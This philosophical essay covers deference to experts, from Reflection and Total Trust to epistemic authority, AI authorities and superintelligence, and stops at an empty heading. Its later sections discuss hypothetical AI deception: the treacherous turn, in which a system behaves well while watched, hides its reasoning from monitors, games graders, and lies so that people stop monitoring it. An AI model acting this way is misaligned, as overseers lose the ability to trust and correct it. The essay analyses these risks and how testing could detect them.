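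## Deferring to a better-informed forecaster

Even an expert you know to be honest may only be able to give you a probability. Suppose you are deciding whether to build a bridge, and you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the ground will bear its weight. An engineer who knows far more about soil than you do puts the chance at 90 per cent. Philosophers have proposed exact rules for how far you should move towards her figure. These rules clarify what it means to trust her, but they don't settle whether you should trust her.

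### Adopting the expert's figure

The simplest rule is to make her 90 per cent your own. Bas van Fraassen introduced a rule like this in 1984 for people's own future opinions, and called it the *Reflection Principle*. If you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain a 25 per cent chance, then on that supposition you should give it 25 per cent today. Haim Gaifman soon extended the idea to other people. In his sense, somebody is an *expert* for you about a claim H if, for every x,

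P(H | her probability for H is x) = x,

where P stands for your probabilities and the upright line means "given that".

Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, points out that this makes "trust the experts" true by definition, because someone counts as your expert only if you already trust her in this way. The rule also has exceptions, even for your own future opinions. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, repeats David Christensen's example of Bob, who expects that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive, which gives him no reason to be confident now.

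### Better evidence and better judgment

The engineer may have drilled test holes you don't know about, or she may be better than you at reading the same survey. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls the first a *database expert* and the second an *analyst expert*. Many experts are both, but the two advantages call for different kinds of deference.

Elga's treatment of evidence starts from a weather forecaster who gives rain a 5 per cent chance, unaware that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5 per cent. You should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding, so if that is 60 per cent, you should be at 60 per cent. Elga calls this treating her as a *guru*. If P′ stands for her probabilities and X for what you know and she doesn't, the rule is

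P(H | her probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X).

Treating a forecaster as a guru still means deferring completely to her judgment, which Elga thinks is rarely reasonable. If she predicted a rain of eggplants, you would conclude she had gone mad. You may also be mistaken about who is a good adviser, so you shouldn't trust even a perfect one absolutely.

When you trust someone's judgment only partly, Elga advises you to set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and ask how likely you would have thought she was to be right if the two of you disagreed. If your answer is 80 per cent, you should be 80 per cent confident that she is right when she does disagree with you. Anyone you rate above 50 per cent counts as your superior on that question. Elga doesn't explain how to arrive at the rating, which he regards as a huge problem that differs by subject.

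### An expert who doubts herself

Reflection also has a problem when experts are unsure of their own expertise. Suppose two engineers have studied your site. Ito gives the ground a 0.9 probability of holding, and Jones gives it 0.2. You are sure that the better judge favors the correct outcome. So either Ito is the better judge and the ground will hold, or Jones is the better judge and it won't. You give each possibility 0.5. The engineers agree that these are the only possibilities, so Ito is 0.9 sure that she is the better judge, and Jones is 0.8 sure that he is.

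You want to defer to the better judge, whoever that is. Suppose you learn that the better judge gives a probability of 0.9 that the ground will hold. That judge must be Ito, so you can be certain that the ground will hold. But by Reflection you should give it only 0.9. The conflict arises because supposing that Ito is the better judge makes you certain that she is, while she isn't certain of it herself. Starting with different probabilities doesn't remove the conflict unless you rule out from the beginning that Ito is the better judge.

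*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert like this *modest*. A rule that let you defer only to people with no doubts about themselves would be absurd, so several philosophers, including Hall and Elga, have proposed a weaker one called *New Reflection*. Under this rule, you adopt the opinion the expert would have if she too learned that she was the expert. Ito would then be certain, as you are, that the ground would hold, which removes the conflict.

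New Reflection is too weak. Suppose each engineer is only 0.2 sure of being the better judge. Ito now gives a probability of 0.2 that the ground will hold, and Jones gives 0.8, but as before, the ground will hold only if Ito is the better judge. If Ito learned that she was the better judge, she would again become certain that the ground would hold, so you still satisfy New Reflection. Yet if you acted on the better judge's actual opinion, you would build the bridge exactly when the ground was going to give way. Dorst and colleagues conclude that a person can satisfy New Reflection while knowing that the supposed expert's opinion always favors the wrong answer.

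### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose a rule of intermediate strength called *Total Trust*. For any quantity and any number t, if you learn only that the expert's estimate of the quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. The rule covers probabilities, because the probability of a claim is an estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. It also covers "at most", because an estimate of at most t for a quantity is an estimate of at least −t for its negative.

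You satisfy Total Trust in the original case, where Ito gives a probability of 0.9 that the ground will hold and Jones gives 0.2. If you learn that the better judge's probability is at least 0.7, the better judge must be Ito, so your own probability rises to 1. The same happens for any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.9. If the threshold is 0.2 or less, you learn nothing, because both engineers' probabilities meet it, but your 0.5 does too. The same reasoning applies to the probability that the ground will fail, which is 0.1 for Ito and 0.8 for Jones. Since there are only two possibilities, an estimate of any other quantity is one of these probabilities rescaled, plus a constant, so it needs no separate check.

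You also expect the better judge to be more accurate than you. A common measure of error is the squared difference between a probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Your error will be 0.5², or 0.25, either way. The better judge's error will be 0.1², or 0.01, if it is Ito, and 0.2², or 0.04, if it is Jones. You think Ito and Jones are equally likely, so you expect the judge's error to be 0.025, a tenth of your own.

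Suppose the bridge would earn you £1 million if the ground held and lose you £3 million if it didn't. If you decide for yourself, you won't build, because with a 0.5 probability that the ground holds, you would expect to lose £1 million. If you leave the decision to the better judge, Ito would build and Jones wouldn't, so you can expect to make £500,000. If a failure would lose you £10 million instead, neither of them would build, and deferring would leave you no worse off.

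According to the main theorem in *Deference Done Better*, this holds in general. You totally trust an expert if and only if, for every decision, you expect to do at least as well using her probabilities as using your own. The decision must still be based on your values, so the theorem doesn't cover an adviser whose goals differ from yours. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Here, a measure is reasonable if people always expect their own estimate to score better than any other particular number. The proof covers only cases with finitely many possibilities.

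Expecting a forecaster to have a smaller squared error than you isn't enough for total trust, as a simplified version of another of the paper's examples shows. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that she will give rain a probability of 0.9, in which case rain would be only 80 per cent likely. Otherwise she will give it 0.4 and it will stay dry. Your own probability for rain is therefore 0.4. Your expected squared error is 0.24 and hers is 0.165, so she is better by that measure. But if she gave rain 0.9, she would accept a bet that wins £1 if it rains and loses £5 if it doesn't, and you would expect her to lose 20p. You therefore shouldn't let her bet with your money, and you don't totally trust her.

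Total Trust also limits your initial opinion, which has to be an average of the opinions the expert might have. If you had given the ground 0.95, you couldn't totally trust the better judge, because you know that neither engineer goes above 0.9. Each possible expert's opinion must in turn be an average of what she would think if she learned that she was the expert and what the other candidates think. Ito's 0.9 meets this condition because it lies between 1 and Jones's 0.2, but her 0.2 in the reversed case doesn't, because it is below both 1 and Jones's 0.8.

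### Trusting someone on one question

Most people defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about everything else. When deference is limited like this, Total Trust can be reasonable without Reflection, even if the expert knows exactly what she thinks. In *Bigger, Badder Bugs*, Levinstein and Spencer (2024) imagine a forecaster of company profits who is so timid that you expect any profit or loss to be twice what she predicts. Suppose she is equally likely to predict a loss of £1 million, no profit, or a profit of £1 million. If you learn that she predicts a profit of exactly £1 million, your estimate should be £2 million, contrary to Reflection. If you learn only that she predicts no loss, your estimate should be £1 million, which Total Trust allows.

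An expert can be overconfident and still deserve this sort of trust. Dorst and colleagues describe four equally likely cases, which we can imagine as rain forecasts. In two of them the forecaster is certain, once that it will rain and once that it will stay dry, and she is right both times. In the other two she gives rain a probability of 0.6, but it rains in only one. If you hear that her figure is exactly 0.6, yours should be 0.5. But if you hear that it is at least 0.6, yours should be two-thirds, and if at most 0.6, one-third.

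Now suppose somebody offers you a bet that wins 45p if it rains and loses 55p if it doesn't. With a probability of 0.5 for rain, you would refuse. If you let the forecaster choose, she would accept in three of the four cases and win in two of them, so you would gain about 9p on average. You should therefore let her choose if you have to decide whether to defer before hearing her forecast. Once you hear that her forecast is 0.6, you should overrule her. *Local Trust* has a similar example, in which you do better by letting an overconfident forecaster called Alice decide, even though you wouldn't adopt her probability of 75 per cent.

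### Where the trust comes from

To apply any of these rules, you must already have some view about how an expert's opinions are related to the truth. Suppose you and your brother both think the probability that the ground is good is 0.5, and then an engineer you have never heard of puts it at 0.9. You think engineers are nine times as likely to give this figure for good ground as for bad ground, while your brother thinks they are equally likely to give it for either. By Bayes's theorem, you should move to 0.9 and he should stay at 0.5. Neither of you has broken any rule of probability. Spohn, too, leaves it to each person to judge which opinions are superior to her own.

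One argument for starting with some trust is that you can't learn from a track record without it. Suppose you think an adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Before she has any record, you should expect her to be right 70 per cent of the time. After ten correct answers in a row, you should expect about 90 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is an expert should expect about 61 per cent after the same ten answers, and about 90 per cent after twenty. But if they had started out certain that she was guessing, no number of correct answers would have changed their mind.

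Anyone who learns from experience has to start by taking seriously the idea that an adviser might be reliable, which is much weaker than trusting her. How seriously they take it at first often doesn't matter, because people who can check enough of her answers end up with nearly the same opinion of her. If nobody can check the answers, people who started with different opinions may disagree forever.

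Elga cites Richard Foley's more positive argument that you have some reason to trust even an anonymous adviser, because people across times and cultures have broadly similar minds and environments. You rely on your own mind without first testing it, so it would be odd to give no weight to a similar one. This seems right, but it supports treating a stranger as roughly your equal, not as your superior. The argument also gets weaker as the adviser becomes less like you.

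Burge's Acceptance Principle might justify leaning towards believing what any engineer tells you. But it applies equally to Ito and Jones, and it doesn't determine whether you should be 60 or 99 per cent confident in what either of them says.

The case against trusting an untested expert is strongest for Total Trust, which rules out even slight doubts about very confident experts. Suppose you learn that she is at least 99 per cent sure of something, and you still think there is a 1 in 20 chance that she is a crank who is right only half the time when she is that sure. Even if she is always right otherwise, your probability can't be more than 97.5 per cent, which is below the 99 per cent that Total Trust requires. Without a record, it is hard to see how you could rule out cranks so thoroughly. You would also have to be sure that the figure she announces is the one she believes.

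People may not need to start with much trust in anyone in particular. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) used a large set of real people's probability judgments to simulate communities whose members had no labels telling them who the experts were. The members gradually learned to give more weight to peers who outperformed them, and learned faster when they shared information about reputations. But this kind of learning depends on finding out who did better, which people can't do for claims that nobody can check.

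You can't get this information just by comparing your answers with the expert's. Elga imagines two friends who disagree about who won each race in a long series of horse races and never learn the results. It would be absurd for either to conclude from the disagreements that he was the better judge, just as Roxanne can't test her petrol gauge by reading it, and equally absurd to conclude that his friend was.

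People often judge advisers by their views on related questions. Elga's example is Ann, who disagrees with Beth about whether people have souls and how important rights are, and therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Elga thinks this is reasonable, and it is hard to see what else Ann could do. But it means that if you are wrong about a whole subject and an expert sees this, you will tend to rate her judgment below your own.

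It therefore seems reasonable to let an untested expert's forecast change yours, but not to adopt hers automatically, let alone to replace your own reasons with her opinion. How much you should change your forecast depends on what you know about people like her, and most of that knowledge is empirical.

### Probabilities for theorems

These rules fit mathematics badly because standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about it. Every logical truth must have probability 1, and so must anything that follows from claims you are certain of. If you are certain of the axioms of arithmetic, you must be certain that 1,009 is prime, even if you haven't done the divisions. Philosophers call this the *problem of logical omniscience*.

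The theory counts even ordinary ignorance as irrational. If you give 0.5 to the claim that 1,009 is prime, you should be willing to pay 50p for a bet that returns £1 if it isn't. Since 1,009 is prime, you are certain to lose the 50p, and somebody who has done the arithmetic can take your money at no risk. Probability theorists usually treat willingness to accept a sure loss as a sign of irrationality, but everybody who hasn't checked whether the number is prime is in this position.

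In Hall's terms, a better mathematician is mainly an analyst expert. She may start from the same axioms as you but be able to derive more from them. The standard theory assumes that everyone has already drawn every conclusion from what they know, so it rules out the advantage that makes her worth listening to. If you and she are both certain of the axioms, you must both give every theorem probability 1, and neither of you can learn a theorem from the other. Spohn accepts this limit and restricts his principles to empirical matters because he thinks the formal sciences need different methods.

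Elga needed a way round the problem to discuss friends who disagree about 5,243,324 × 922. Following Daniel Garber, he treats arithmetical claims as if they were independent facts, like whether it rained in two different towns. You can then be 70 per cent sure that the answer is 4,834,344,728. The model allows your probabilities to change as you do the arithmetic, but doesn't represent the reasoning that changes them. That is enough for Elga's purpose, but such a model doesn't explain why finding a remainder when you divide 1,009 by each of the eleven primes up to 31 should make you certain that 1,009 is prime.

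With Garber's method, you can also apply Total Trust to a conjecture. You list two possibilities, that it is true and that it is false, even though one of them is impossible and you don't know which. The theorem about decisions still holds, since its proof works for any finite list of possibilities. So if you totally trust a mathematician, you expect to do at least as well betting with her probabilities as with your own.

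However, your expectation is now partly an average over something that couldn't happen, and the rules of probability do little to make it sensible. Suppose you assign a probability of 0.3 to a conjecture and 0.6 to a lemma that is in fact equivalent to it. The standard theory forbids this, but under Garber's method you have made no mistake until somebody shows you the equivalence. Researchers have developed more demanding theories for reasoners with limited time, such as logical induction.

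A good track record would give you a stronger reason to trust the mathematician's probabilities, but like other track records it would mostly cover the easier questions, in this case the conjectures people have managed to settle.

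## Whether a superintelligence's beliefs should replace ours

We want to see a forecaster's record because we don't know in advance how good she is. If we knew that a reasoner was far better than any human at nearly everything, we might not need a record. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a reasoner a *superintelligence* in his 2014 book of that name. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, he also proposed that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

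### Bostrom's principle as an argument

We can set the principle out like this:

1. On most topics, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.
2. If a reasoner's beliefs on a topic are more likely to be true than ours, we should adopt them where we can.
3. So on most topics, we should adopt a superintelligence's beliefs where we can.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, and premise 2 is about how to pursue the truth. Neither depends on a superintelligence having answered any question correctly, so if the argument works, it works before any superintelligence exists. This mattered to Bostrom because he was discussing what goals people should give a superintelligence. They would have to decide that before it had a track record, and any list of values they wrote down would contain their own mistakes. He thought it might be better to describe what they wanted indirectly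 and let the superintelligence work out the details.

However, the argument doesn't establish that any particular system is a superintelligence. Suppose a company announces that its new model is one. You have a reason to adopt the model's beliefs only if you have a reason to believe the company, which would have to come from tests of the model, knowledge of how the company built it, or the company's reputation. You can't work out whom to trust from the argument alone, or from Gaifman's definition of an expert. The a priori part of Bostrom's principle is therefore a conditional: if this system is a superintelligence, its beliefs are probably better than yours.

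The words "on most topics" and "where we can" also need explaining. The first is there because a superintelligence might know more chemistry than everyone alive and still not know where you left your keys. The second is there because you can't adopt its beliefs without knowing what they are, and you only know what it tells you.

### Zagzebski's defence of authority

Premise 2 is stronger than it looks, because adopting someone's belief goes further than giving it weight. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has given the fullest defence of adopting beliefs in this way. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014), she says she wanted to show that even people who value thinking for themselves can have good reason to believe things on authority, including that of a church.

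Zagzebski argues that it is rational to trust your senses and memory even though you can't test them without relying on them. Other people have similar faculties, so to be consistent you should trust theirs to some extent too. If somebody believes something, that always gives you a reason to believe it, though perhaps one that is easily defeated.

In a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, Baril doubts the inference from trusting yourself to trusting others. Zagzebski holds that trusting yourself is rational because it best resolves the inner conflict you feel when you discover that you can't test your own faculties. Baril compares this to being offered a cupcake for trusting yourself, which would give you no reason to trust Joe, even if his faculties were just like yours. This is a good objection to the argument that you should trust others because their faculties are similar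 to yours. That argument would give little support to trusting a superintelligence anyway, since it would be so unlike us. But Zagzebski also defends authority by appealing to superior reliability, which doesn't depend on similarity.

She models authority on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Raz thought, roughly, that a government has authority over you if you are more likely to act on the reasons you already have by obeying it than by deciding for yourself. For example, you have good reason not to eat poisonous shellfish, and you will probably eat fewer of them if you obey the inspector who closes the beach. Similarly, Zagzebski holds that someone's belief has authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to believe truths and avoid falsehoods by believing what she does than by working things out yourself. (In another version, what matters is whether the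 belief would survive your own careful reflection.)

When this condition is met, the authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", in Zagzebski's words, rather than being added to them. This *preemption thesis* goes further than Total Trust, which lets you keep using your own evidence. Authority is also *content-independent*, which means that you would have had reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it. Zagzebski thinks an authority doesn't have to be a person and that even a satellite navigation system can be one. On this view, lacking a mind wouldn't by itself stop a superintelligence from being an authority.

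### What your own opinion adds

Suppose you and a doctor answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about medicine. She gets 90 right, you get 60 right, and your mistakes are independent of hers. You can expect to disagree on 42 questions, and she will be right on 36 of them. If you adopt all her answers, you will get 90 right. But suppose you keep your own answers to 14 of the disputed questions because you feel sure of them, and feeling sure doesn't make you more likely to be right. You will typically lose 12 correct answers, gain 2, and end up with 80.

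Averaging your probabilities with the doctor's doesn't help. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of each of her answers and you are 60 per cent sure of each of yours. If you adopt her probabilities, your average squared error is 0.09. If you average them with your own, it rises to about 0.126. Raz made a similar argument about buying and selling shares. If your adviser knows the market better than you do, you will do worse overall by sometimes overruling her than by always following her advice.

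Your own answers still carry some information, though. When you agree with the doctor, she is right 93 per cent of the time, and when you disagree, she is right 86 per cent of the time. If you knew these figures, you would still adopt all her answers, but you would be more confident in the ones you agreed with, and your average squared error would be about 0.089. Weighing your own opinion correctly is therefore slightly better than ignoring it, but weighing it badly is much worse. That makes preemption a sensible policy for people who don't know how much weight their own opinions deserve, which is most people when they deal with an expert. Preemption also sacrifices less accuracy as the expert gets better. If the doctor were right 999 times in 1,000, you would be right in only about 1 disagreement in 667.

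Arnon Keren objects that Raz's argument leaves out the option of suspending judgment about whether a claim is true. You have no such option with shares, which you must either sell or keep. Suppose you count a false belief as ten times as bad as a true belief is good. If you adopt all the doctor's answers, you gain 90 points for the true ones and lose 100 for the false ones, for a total of −10. If you believe her only when you agree with her, and suspend judgment on the other 42 questions, you gain 54 points for true beliefs and lose 40 for false ones, for a total of 14.

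Zagzebski replies that the doctor can suspend judgment too, and that you will do best if you believe when she believes and suspend judgment when she does. This works if the doctor suspends judgment on the questions she is likely to get wrong. In the example, though, your answers contain information about her mistakes that she doesn't have. If you gave her your answers first, she could take them into account, and then you would have no reason to use them again.

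### When the authority has already seen your evidence

An expert has usually seen the evidence you rely on. Constantin and Grundmann, in a workshop paper also called *Epistemic Authority*, use this to defend a limited form of preemption. When you learn what an authority believes, you typically also get good reason to think that she formed her belief by evaluating your evidence better than you did. That undercuts your own use of the evidence, much as learning that your coffee was drugged undercuts your reliance on a division you have just done.

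Suppose you have a rash and a fever, and conclude that you have measles. A doctor examines you and says you don't. If you reason that she is probably right but that the rash is still evidence for measles, you are counting the rash twice, because she has already considered it. This double counting explains why your reasons lose their force, which an argument about overall success doesn't explain.

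Your own reasons still matter when the authority hasn't considered them. If your brother had measles last week and you forgot to tell the doctor, her opinion doesn't take account of it, and you should either tell her or allow for it yourself. Jennifer Lackey, one of the main critics of preemption, argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that you should neither always add an authority's reasons to your own nor always replace your own with them. That seems right, since what you should do depends on what the authority has already considered.

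In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger argues that preemption is problematic when you and the authority agree, especially when you share a belief for the same reasons. Suppose you have divided 1,009 by the eleven primes up to 31, and then a mathematician tells you that it is prime. According to the preemption thesis, you should now believe this only because she does. It would be odd for your belief to depend on her in this way, because if you later discovered that she was a fraud, you would want to fall back on your divisions.

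A defender of preemption can say that you still have the divisions and can return to them if she loses her authority. But it is hard to see what you gain by setting them aside until then. Raz didn't require this of political authority, which he thought excludes only your reasons against doing what it directs. The divisions also let you understand why 1,009 is prime, which her word can't do. Zagzebski accepts something similar about morality, that you can take beliefs from an authority but not understanding. So even someone who let a superintelligence decide what they believe would have a reason to keep working things out themselves.

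### Outrageous claims

Preemption also seems to leave you with no reason to reject an authority's claim, even when it is absurd. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* discusses a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. If her opinion has replaced all your reasons, you have none left for refusing. Lackey thinks this counts heavily against preemption. One of her examples is a trusted pastor who tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. People who have learned to treat him as an authority may be unable to see that he is wrong, because the policy that made them believe him also makes them set aside their own reasons for doubting him.

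Grundmann replies that an authority's judgment replaces only your reasons within her field. Suppose a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour. She knows more about medicine than you do, but you don't need medicine to work out that this is more than one pill every second. So you can reject her advice without using any of the reasons her judgment replaces.

This doesn't allow you to reject everything that sounds absurd, and Grundmann thinks it shouldn't. If you add 12 metres to a rope tied tightly round the equator and lift it evenly all the way round, it will be 1.9 metres off the ground, because the radius of a circle grows by the extra length divided by 2π. Most people guess that it would hardly leave the ground. A person who rejected every statement that seemed obviously false would never learn the right answer from a mathematician.

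Grundmann's reply works well for a human expert but less well for a superintelligence, because hardly any reasons would lie outside its field. It would be better than you at medicine, but also at arithmetic, judging what a person can swallow and noticing when advice is absurd. The more subjects it excelled in, the fewer independent reasons you would have for rejecting a mistake. You would also expect many of its true claims to strike you as outrageous, so the apparent absurdity of a claim would be weaker evidence than usual that it was false.

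You could still use evidence about the source. If a doctor slurs her words and smells of gin, you don't need to know any medicine to doubt her. But it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a superintelligence.

### Artificial epistemic authorities

Philosophers have begun to ask whether present AI systems can be authorities. Rico Hauswald calls systems that qualify *artificial epistemic authorities*. Lange (2025) explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the answer depends partly on how authority is defined. AI systems may not qualify if an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons for them, but some do if it only has to be in a better position than you to provide reliable information. Lange finds it so natural to treat some systems as authorities that he counts this against definitions that require beliefs.

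The case for preemption, in which an authority's belief replaces our own reasoning, looks stronger for AI systems because they don't get tired and may be more accurate than any doctor. But Lange argues that the objections get stronger too. A system's general success may lead people to assume wrongly that it has considered everything they know. Systems that choose what people read can also shape the opinions people would need to criticise those systems. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict gives up her reasons without getting new ones she can examine.

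Lange therefore recommends a *total evidence* view, on which you add the system's output to your own reasons. You should defer to the system unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- A human or artificial authority of similar reliability disagrees.
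- You have a reason of your own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

For example, a system given only a patient's scan estimates a 70 per cent chance of a tumour because of a shadow on the lung. Her doctor knows she had an operation last year that can leave such a shadow. Suppose that, among patients with shadows like this one, the operation is four times as common in those without a tumour as in those with one. The doctor should then lower the chance to about 37 per cent. The doctor could also tell the system about the operation and ask again, as Lange recommends.

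Lange's view is closer to preemption than it sounds. When none of the conditions holds, you defer, and your own opinion of the scan doesn't affect the result. When you know something the system doesn't, Constantin and Grundmann would also let you use it. Lange and the defenders of limited preemption would therefore give the doctor much the same advice. The practical difference is that Lange wants people to keep exercising their judgment, partly because a doctor who always defers will lose the skill she needs to notice when the system is wrong.

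Lange's conditions conflict more clearly with Bostrom's principle. Nobody can have validated a system on questions harder than any that people have settled, so the first condition counts against deferring to a superintelligence just where it would be most useful. The other conditions would also be hard to apply. People might not recognise a superintelligence's biases, there might be no comparable authority to disagree with it, and they could seldom be sure that it had overlooked something. Lange thought in 2025 that few existing systems met these conditions, though some that read medical images came close.

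### Reasoning on display

Lange observes that human experts show signs of being out of their depth, such as hesitation and self-doubt, while AI systems don't. Many language models now display something like these signs in their *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps they produce before answering. A model may write, for example, that it is reconsidering an assumption, and users often see these steps or a summary of them.

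*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that showing users a model's reasoning steps makes it easier to defer to the model for bad reasons. The steps improve the model's answers, but studies have found that they don't always reflect how it reached an answer. Users may see a smaller model's summary, or just a label such as "evaluating". They may still come to think of the model as something that reasons, and so as something they could leave the reasoning to.

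Lack and colleagues don't claim that displayed reasoning is enough to make people defer. You know your neighbour can think, but you wouldn't ask him to work out the dose of a drug. People must also think the model is better than they are, and its reputation for superhuman intelligence may persuade them of that. Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often this happens, but they cite some suggestive evidence, including a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source.

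The conclusion that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers goes too far, at least for reasons that users can check. If a model says that 1,007 is composite because it equals 19 × 53, you can do the multiplication yourself, so it doesn't matter how the model found the factors. Displayed reasoning is more dangerous when you can't judge the argument and take its careful tone as a sign that the answer is right. For example, a patient who reads that a model has "weighed the risks" of an operation learns very little about the risks or whether the model weighed them.

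People are better at judging machines when they find out the results. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long it will take to finish. Its owner soon learns to ignore the estimate. When nobody checks an answer, the user may have only the explanation to judge it by.

### From what it believes to what it says

Bostrom's principle concerns a superintelligence's beliefs, which might be accurate even if its statements were not, so to learn from it you also need to know that it is sincere. According to Baril, Zagzebski argues that you naturally tell the truth unless you have a special reason not to, and that because other people are basically like you, you have some reason to think they are truthful too. This argument is hard to extend to a superintelligence, which need not be like you at all. Burge's Acceptance Principle would let you presume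 that it was sincere, but only while you had no sign that a special interest was influencing what it said.

Some philosophers think that a superintelligence would be good because it is intelligent. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, is somewhat sympathetic to this idea. If there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent being is more likely to discover them and, he suggests, to act on them. If so, we would have an a priori reason to expect a superintelligence to be honest.

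Discovering what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. A swindler may know that fraud is wrong, and may even be good at fraud because he understands how honest people think. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. He may be wrong about some goals, but we would need a strong argument to rule out a superintelligence that lies to us, and nobody seems to have one.

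Bostrom also explains why observing a system might not reveal its goals. A capable system whose goals people would oppose could realise that it will do best by behaving well while they can stop it. It would reveal its real aims only when, as he puts it, "it no longer matters whether we find out". He calls this the *treacherous turn*. Because of it, a long record of honest answers might be poor evidence that the next one will be honest. This is consistent with his principle of deference, because the system's beliefs could be true all along.

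### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Danaher compares the treacherous turn with *sceptical theism*, a position in the philosophy of religion. Many atheists argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if it was necessary for some greater good. William Rowe gave the example of a deer that dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire. He argued that since its suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, it probably doesn't, and so there is probably no such God. Sceptical theists reply that the goods we know of may not be representative of all the goods there are, so our failure to see a reason for the deer's suffering doesn't make it likely that God has none.

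In Danaher's view, Bostrom rejects a similar inference. Some people propose testing a system in a closed environment and releasing it if it seems benevolent. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence could seem benevolent without being so, because it could plan further ahead than we can follow. In both replies, the difference between our minds and a far greater one is the reason we can't conclude that things are as they seem.

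Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much. Suppose you find a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If, for all you know, God has a good reason to let the child suffer, then for all you know you shouldn't help. Danaher thinks that the treacherous turn may similarly paralyse our dealings with AI. If a system could hide its abilities, even a self-driving car might already be a superintelligence waiting until it can turn on us.

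Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. One is that the treacherous turn is absurd and we should go on trusting careful tests. The other is that Bostrom isn't worried enough and we should stop developing AI altogether. Danaher thinks people in this debate need to decide how likely a frightening possibility has to be before they take it seriously.

A calculation helps with that. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is a deceiver, and it then behaves well in 1,000 tests, as an honest system certainly would. How far this should reassure you depends on how often a deceiver would give itself away:

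| How often a deceiver would slip up | Chance that the system is a deceiver after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 1 test in 100 | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 test in 1,000 | about 4 per cent |
| Never | 10 per cent |

Testing a machine for deception is worthless only if a deceptive machine would never slip up. In that case it would always pass, just as Roxanne's petrol gauge would have passed her test whatever it read. A self-driving car that can't reliably recognise a traffic cone probably couldn't hide a plan for years, so we can learn a lot from testing it. As systems get better at recognising tests, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence that they can be trusted. We can therefore accept the argument for the treacherous turn without suspecting every machine equally.

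This also answers one of Danaher's reasons for thinking the treacherous turn absurd, that it merely repeats David Hume's doubt about induction. Hume pointed out that the sun's having risen every day so far doesn't prove that it will rise tomorrow, and the same doubt applies to any prediction from past experience. Bostrom's worry is about a particular kind of system that would have a reason to behave well now and badly later, which gives us a specific ground for suspicion that we don't have about the sunrise.

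The comparison with sceptical theism also fails because people can study AI systems in ways they cannot study God. Danaher notes that believers think God made everything, so the whole world is evidence about God's intentions, while a system in a closed environment provides much less. He concludes that we should be more sceptical about a superintelligence than about God. But people build AI systems, so they can vary the training, compare weaker versions with stronger ones, and examine what happens inside them. Bostrom argues that a clever enough system might know that people were watching its thoughts and disguise them. That is possible, but researchers can investigate how well systems can do this, and weaker systems are a reasonable place to start.

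### Training that favours the grader

The 10 per cent in the calculation was an assumption. A better estimate would draw on evidence about how training affects what systems aim at. Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, either a person or a program, scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained like this could come to aim at doing the task well or at getting a high score, and the difference shows only when the two aims lead to different behaviour.

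Whether an answer can be checked matters for sincerity because a grader can reward true answers only if it can recognise them. When the grader can check an answer, pleasing the grader and telling the truth usually lead to the same answer. When it can't, a model that aims to please the grader has reason to say whatever the grader would find convincing. An excellent record on questions that people can check might therefore give little support to the model's other answers.

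A model like this needn't have the kind of long-term plan Bostrom described. If its only goal were to get high scores, that goal might not depend on anything that happened after the grading.

Even so, training could give a model something that works like a special interest, and people who know this have reason to want evidence that their model doesn't have one. That evidence would have to concern how the model was trained or how it behaves when the grader would reward a false answer. More correct answers to ordinary questions wouldn't provide it.

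The arithmetic in favour of deference is also less persuasive if the superintelligence may be insincere. The doctor's ten wrong answers were honest mistakes caused by gaps in her knowledge, but a deceiver can choose which questions to answer falsely. Suppose a superintelligence answers 1,000 questions and lies only when you ask whether people still need to monitor it. If you would have got 600 right on your own, adopting all of its answers would give you 399 more true beliefs. But you would also stop monitoring it, which could do more harm than the additional true beliefs did good.

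## What a reasoner can prove about a stronger successor

Suppose an AI system designs its own successor and gives it the same goals, so that neither has any reason to deceive the other. The older system still has to decide whether the successor reasons well enough to take over. The successor has no track record yet, but the older system can study its design and might try to prove that the successor will make good decisions. Two theorems of logic make such a proof difficult.

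### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

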